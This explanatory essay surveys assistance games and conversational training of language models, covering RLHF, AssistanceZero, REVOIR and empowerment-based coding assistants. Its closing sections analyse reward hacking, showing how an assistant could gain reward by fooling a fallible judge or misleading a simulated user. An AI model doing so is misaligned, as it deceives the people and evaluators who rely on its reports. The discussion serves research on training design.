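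The method works if each goal has its own best signals and the human can send them without losing reward. The office-supplies game does not qualify, since the human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to make one of each item. When the conditions hold, the amount of computation grows only with the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With ten goals and four actions for each player, there are 160 combinations, compared with more than four million pairs in the original POMDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one action is the best signal for several goals to future work.

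Their pragmatic assistant is the kind that Milli and Dragan warned about. With b = 0.2 and perfectly rational players, the average rewards in the block example are:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic assistant does worse with a literal human because someone who wants the tall shape and is not thinking about signals will start at the side half the time, and the assistant will then build the wide shape.

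Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that average reward isn't all that matters when the human model is wrong, because a pragmatic assistant still responds more to what the human does and so gives them more control over the result. In the example, a person who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic assistant can learn to start on top next time, but no move will get the wide shape from the literal assistant. This is a good reason to prefer the pragmatic assistant for someone who will use it often and can discover the code, but the warning still applies to someone who uses it once. The paper tests the method only on calculated beliefs, so nobody yet knows how quickly people would learn such a code.

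## Why large models were trained by another route

By 2022, developers of large language models usually relied on RLHF. In his 2026 retrospective, Chan describes this as a much cruder method than the ones he and his co-authors had been studying. No human acts alongside the model during training, and the method does not represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues still called pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and RLHF or its variants the dominant way to build general assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that developers increasingly train assistants on interactions with simulated people.

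Research on assistance games meanwhile stayed small. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an undated entry in a review of AI safety research, lists five papers, and Dragan co-wrote three of them. People who know the field have given several explanations for this, most of them before AssistanceZero, so its results partly test those explanations.

### The cost of computation

Chan's main explanation is that assistance games were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. RLHF avoids the planning over beliefs that makes exact solutions so hard to compute. It usually trains on one reply at a time, and once the reward model exists, the remaining task is to find replies that score well.

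But engineers rarely need exact solutions. In 2017, Chan's own project instead used PPO to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network had to keep track of what the simulated gambler knew, without an explicit list of probabilities. Chan then ran a conventional POMDP solver for hours and confirmed that the network's policy was optimal in some of the games.

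AssistanceZero later handled a far larger game, so the claim that large assistance games are simply intractable is no longer convincing. However, PPO, which developers often use for RLHF, had failed at the same task, and nobody in 2022 had an algorithm like AssistanceZero. Computational difficulty therefore explains what developers chose in 2022 better than it explains what they do now.

### The missing person

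An assistance game also needs a human model that can respond to whatever the assistant does. RLHF has a human model too, since it uses the Boltzmann formula to interpret people's comparisons, but that formula only has to predict which of two finished replies a person will prefer, not what the person will write next.

Real people cannot supply all those responses during training. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask questions in up to 300 rounds of 256 conversations each. With about eight questions per conversation, a full run needs around 600,000 answers. The researchers used a language model to answer the questions.

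This option did not exist when most of the theory appeared. Chan notes that the paper on assistive bandits came out a month before GPT-2, an early language model, was announced in February 2019. He says language models became able to imitate human text competently in about 2022, and by then RLHF was already the default. The explanation that large models were trained by another route because there was no usable human model therefore fits the timing well.

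AssistanceZero weakens this explanation for the present. Its human model needed only a few recorded building sessions, and the resulting assistant helped people who weren't in them. But conversations vary far more than building sessions, so a small sample may not be enough for a chatbot.

### What training selects

Shah gave a different kind of reason in 2022. He called assistance games a great framework but said he did not work on them because they didn't seem to offer a solution if general AI came from scaling up deep learning. His argument has four steps:

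1. Deep learning searches for a program that does well on the training objective. The intelligent part is the program it finds, not the search.
2. For assistance games to provide safety, the program itself must remain uncertain about what people want and learn from what they do.
3. Training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs.
4. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs. Some reason like an assistant in a CIRL game and others do not.

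Suppose every ambiguous request in a chatbot's training happens to be short. One program might track what the user could mean and ask a question when the difference matters. Another might ask a question whenever a request has fewer than ten words. Both would earn the same reward throughout training. If a user later sent a long request with an ambiguous deadline, only the first program would ask about it.

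Shah added that he would be excited about assistance games if general AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero partly fits that description, because it plans by search during training and designers can read its belief about the goal from one of the network's outputs, the goal head. But the trained assistant did equally well without the search, using only its policy head, which is a learned program of the kind Shah described. The results do not show that the assistant would become cautious if the goal head became uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of building.

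AssistanceZero therefore shows that training can produce the behaviour of a good assistant, which Shah had not denied. His doubt about safety still stands. His argument does less to explain why companies chose RLHF, because RLHF also selects programs by their behaviour. It mostly explains why a safety researcher who liked assistance games would work on something else.

### Few results, and doubts about deep learning

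Chan also thinks the formalism was not very fruitful, even as theory. He says that almost nobody in AI safety has built on his bandit paper, and that researchers had good reason to stop studying formal models of reward learning. Reviewers raised a similar concern about an early version submitted to a conference in 2018, asking what readers should take away from the framework and its small experiments.

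This judgement seems too harsh if it covers the whole field. Work on partially observable games since 2024 has produced results that are hard to guess in advance, such as the finding that giving a human more information can make an assistant defer less. AssistanceZero is weaker evidence against Chan because it took only the definition of the game and the reduction to a single-agent POMDP from the theory, then relied on methods from game-playing AI. Its success supports the assistance game as a training problem more than it supports the theorems.

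Ngo has pointed instead to the doubts of Russell, the main advocate of assistance games, about whether deep learning would lead to general AI. These doubts may have affected how Russell presented the idea, but people around him still used neural networks. Chan trained his networks at CHAI in 2017. Shah says his 2020 paper on assistance used deep reinforcement learning and that much of the early work on RLHF took place at CHAI. Russell himself is a co-author of the AssistanceZero paper.

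### The dispute of 2023

In 2023, critics of AI safety research wrote in a forum post that Russell's agenda was "now widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning." They cited Shah and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher.

A reader who followed the two links objected that neither supported the claim. The Shah link led to his reviews of *Human Compatible* and several papers, including one that applied deep reinforcement learning to a game like CIRL. The Turner link led to a page with a criticism of CIRL, but the criticism wasn't that CIRL is irrelevant to deep learning.

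Shah agreed that the critics had misrepresented him. He divided the alignment problem into what an AI system should do in theory and how to make it do that. Assistance games address what it should do, and deep learning is a way of making it do something, so researchers can use deep learning to solve assistance games. Shah thought that making systems do what people intend was the more pressing problem, and said it was fair to describe him as mildly against further work on assistance games.

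When the reader asked Turner, he replied that he thought, with moderate confidence, that the agenda was mostly irrelevant. The critics were right about him, one of the two researchers they cited, though the sources they linked to didn't show it. Two researchers who disagree are also poor evidence of how the agenda is "widely seen".

Shah described chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as "very assistance-flavored", since they wait for requests and help with them, and counted this as a successful prediction. But he thought CHAI's work on CIRL was unlikely to have done much to cause it, which made the research look less useful in hindsight.

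### Assistance games for language models

Some recent projects use assistance games explicitly with language models, but they leave the model's weights unchanged. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives another explanation of why such projects took so long to appear. Earlier games assumed that a person's goal was fixed and came from a list or formula that the designer knew, but in conversation people revise their goals and express them in words that no designer could list in advance.

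Ma and colleagues, who include Hadfield-Menell, replace the single θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. In their example, a person asks a grocery-shopping assistant for cake ingredients, then says the cake should be vanilla and serve twelve people, and later adds that it must contain no dairy.

Their program, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals that fit the conversation and remove unlikely ones. In one version, the model also compares the sets in pairs. The set that seems more likely gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. A set's score is its win points divided by its total points, so a set with three wins and one loss would score 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

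This resembles a belief, but it is not the probability that Bayes' rule would give, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the result is optimal. They report that their method aligns better with simulated users' wishes in shopping, household and coding tasks than programs that do not track goals explicitly.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, stay closer to the original mathematics. They define a conversational assistance game, fix a model of the user, and approximate a solution with a program called REVOIR. At each turn it goes through these steps:

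1. A language model proposes several possible intentions and weighs how well each fits the conversation.
2. The program simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost of asking and answering, and compares the result with the value of acting now.
4. It asks only if asking has the higher value.

The calculation also covers users who correct mistakes. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, the right result is worth 1, and each question or correction reduces that value by 0.1. If the assistant has only one chance, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5, and asking first has a value of 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong result and nothing else is lost, acting at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the assistant should act on its best guess. In a test with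 ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when corrections were possible, while the other methods that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried did not adapt this way.

They also tested it on cooking tasks where a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did this even though it asked all its questions before it started to cook, which is the two-phase arrangement that Shah and his co-authors identified with reward learning. The result therefore shows the value of choosing questions well, but not of mixing questions with action.

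REVOIR partly avoids Shah's objection about learned programs, because its designers wrote the rule for when to ask. But language models still generate the intentions, weigh them and simulate the user. The method also looks only one step ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not tested it with real people.

### Keeping the human's options open

Another line of research tries to help people without inferring what they want. It uses empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can influence what happens later. For n actions starting in state s, empowerment is

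max I(aⁿ; s′ | s),

where aⁿ is the sequence of actions and s′ the state that results. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the actions reveal about the result, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If a locked cupboard leaves only two outcomes, they have 1 bit. An assistant can increase their empowerment by unlocking the cupboard, even if it has no idea what they want from it.

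*AvE* had applied this idea to assistance in 2020, estimating empowerment by simulating random actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) used a related measure that a neural network could learn more efficiently. Both projects used simple environments that resembled grids or video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models that help people write code.

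Programmers often accept a long suggestion from such a model and then have to repair the part where it guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted a model that would write the predictable part and stop before the programmer had to make a decision. Their method starts with code that people have already written:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to calculate how likely each possible length of the real continuation is.
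3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the next five pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first four together have a probability of about 0.68, and adding the fifth reduces this to 0.20. The assistant therefore learns to write the first four and leave the fifth to the programmer.

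In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In simulations, it raised the success rate of a language model playing a programmer by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained only to imitate the code.

Ellis and colleagues call empowerment methods a special case of assistance games, with empowerment standing in for the human's reward. This is true of the formal setting, but the assistant no longer has a belief about θ to update, which is what made the setting distinctive. In the pie example, it would make the dough for Alice and stop. It would have no reason to ask about the filling, or to remember that she always chooses apple. The advantage is that its designers need neither a list of possible goals nor feedback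 from users.

### A recipe for training language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end the AssistanceZero paper with a proposal for replacing RLHF. They have not tried it, but they describe how to turn a conversation into an assistance game:

1. The human and the assistant take turns sending messages. The state is everything they have written so far, and the game ends when the human ends the conversation.
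2. The reward parameters θ are a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection of things people might want done.
3. A language model plays the human. It sees the description and tries to get the task done. Developers could also fine-tune it on real conversations.
4. The assistant sees only the conversation.
5. Another language model reads the description after the conversation and judges whether the assistant completed the task.
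6. Training rewards the assistant according to that judgement.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect assistance games to have two advantages over RLHF. Because the reward depends on the whole conversation, the assistant can gain by asking a question early. And because the judge knows the real task, the assistant should gain less by making the human believe it has succeeded.

As of October 2026, no published project appears to train a language model in a setting its authors call an assistance game, but several use most of the same steps. CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, trained assistants on simulated future conversations. According to Pranav M R and colleagues, the reward combined task success with efficiency and engagement, and the evaluation included real people working on open-ended writing.

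### Who plays the human

Suh and colleagues came closest to the recipe. They cite AssistanceZero but do not present their own work as an assistance game. They used a language model to summarise what users had wanted in real conversations from a public collection. A simulated user then pursued the aims in each summary over a conversation of up to five exchanges, while the assistant saw only the messages. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to earn higher scores from two judging models, which saw both the messages and the summary.

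Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user, to find out how much it matters. They compared language models given different instructions for playing a user with a model fine-tuned on messages from real users. The table shows how often the resulting assistants beat the untrained assistant on WildBench, a test based on real requests, and the scores out of 100 that the judges gave them for conversations with two of the simulated users.

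| Simulated user during training | Wins against untrained assistant | Score with basic role-player | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-player with assigned personality | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

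All four kinds of training look about equally good when the assistant talks to the basic role-player, but differences appear with a more realistic user. Suh and colleagues explain that role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable, while real people withhold information, phrase things confusingly and get frustrated.

They then asked 283 people to write texts with pairs of assistants and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained one, no detectable improvement, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58%. A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly on WildBench, but a larger fine-tuned model did, raising the win rate against the untrained assistant to 75%.

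These results agree with the Minecraft experiments, where human models based on recorded behaviour produced better assistants than models that simply pursued the reward. Step 3 of the recipe also proved harder than it sounds, because prompting a language model to act as a human was not enough. The model had to be fine-tuned, which Laidlaw and colleagues mention as an option. The assistants were small, with three billion parameters, and the study with people covered only writing, so the size of the benefit could differ for a leading model.

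Fine-tuning has its own difficulties. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which also trains models to imitate users, notes that real users typically leave a conversation without saying whether it helped. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that simulated users often lose track of their goals, which can lead to misleading rewards. In an assistance game, losing track of the goal means θ changes mid-conversation without the judge knowing.

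### Learning what to ask

Research on clarifying questions has reached similar methods by building on different work. Pranav M R and colleagues start from older research on the value of information and on computer interfaces that ask users about their preferences, and cite neither the 2016 CIRL paper nor AssistanceZero. They describe two earlier ways of training language models to ask clarifying questions. One selects conversations that make an ideal answer more likely. The other simulates people who mean different things by the same question, and favours the clarifying question that best helps the assistant answer each of them.

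In their own experiment, the hidden goal is a detailed description of a photograph. A language model splits the description into details, hides between 1 and 15 of them, and turns the rest into a short request for an image. The assistant asks a simulated user one question for each hidden detail, though it doesn't know in advance how many there are. It then writes a full description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that a judging model finds in that description.

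Training raised that share from 28% to 78%. When Pranav M R and colleagues allowed no questions, the trained assistant recovered 14% and the untrained one 15%, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from guessing better.

They then tested it with 76 people, who looked at a photograph and tried to get an image like it. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images also became more similar to the photograph. But the questions and answers were longer, so people and the assistant exchanged more words overall.

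This assistant learned to ask good questions but not to judge when it still needed to ask more, so it did not learn the central trade-off of an assistance game. During training, it had to ask a fixed number of questions, and asking carried no penalty. When the researchers later let it decide when to stop, it usually stopped earlier and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of what was missing. This is a small example of the gap Shah described, because training improved the behaviour it rewarded but never tested the assistant's decision to stop.

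### Who knows the true goal

In Minecraft, the true goal was a real house, and the computer could count the correct blocks. In the training method for language models, the goal has to be written down. Suh and colleagues had a model infer it from what users said, and Pranav M R and colleagues took it from a description of a picture. A goal written down in these ways leaves out anything that people care about but don't mention.

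Suppose a man asks for a shorter version of his speech and wants to keep a joke about his sister, but doesn't say so. If the summary of his goal is only "make the speech shorter", the judge has no reason to reward an assistant that keeps the joke. The assistant can't learn to ask about this preference either, because the simulated user is given the same summary and would have to invent an answer. Training can therefore teach an assistant to discover only things that the designers knew and hid from it.

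The judge may also be wrong about whether the assistant achieved the goal. Suppose an honest style of answer completes a task 60% of the time and the judge recognises every failure. A more polished style completes it only 40% of the time, but the judge mistakes half of its failures for successes. The judge then gives the polished style an average reward of

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7,

compared with 0.6 for the honest one. Training will favour the polished style even though it helps people less. It does so whenever the judge misses more than a third of the polished failures.

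Uncertainty about θ gives no protection here. The assistant could know exactly what the human wants and still earn more reward by satisfying the judge instead, much like the assistant with a sign error in Carey's games. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that the incentive to deceive would be smaller than in RLHF, because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would know the task. The claim seems reasonable for mistakes that a careful reader can find. It is less reassuring if the judge and the assistant are similar models, since they may miss the same mistakes.

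Suh and colleagues guarded against this by using different judges for the WildBench test than for training. Their results also show how far the reward in such a game can diverge from actual helpfulness. The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points in its own training game but was no better with people. The training scores alone would not have revealed this failure. The simulated user caused it, because the same judges produced a useful assistant when the simulated user was more realistic.

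Some designs remove the separate judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) includes a version where the simulated user supplies the reward. This is cheaper, but an assistant that misleads the user then earns the reward for success. The recipe was meant to reduce this problem with RLHF.

For code, where the goal can be a set of tests, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest hiding some of the tests from the simulated human. The assistant would then be rewarded for finding bugs the human would miss. A computer can run the tests, so a persuasive explanation cannot make broken code pass. The tests still have to cover what the programmer wants, and someone has to write them before training begins.
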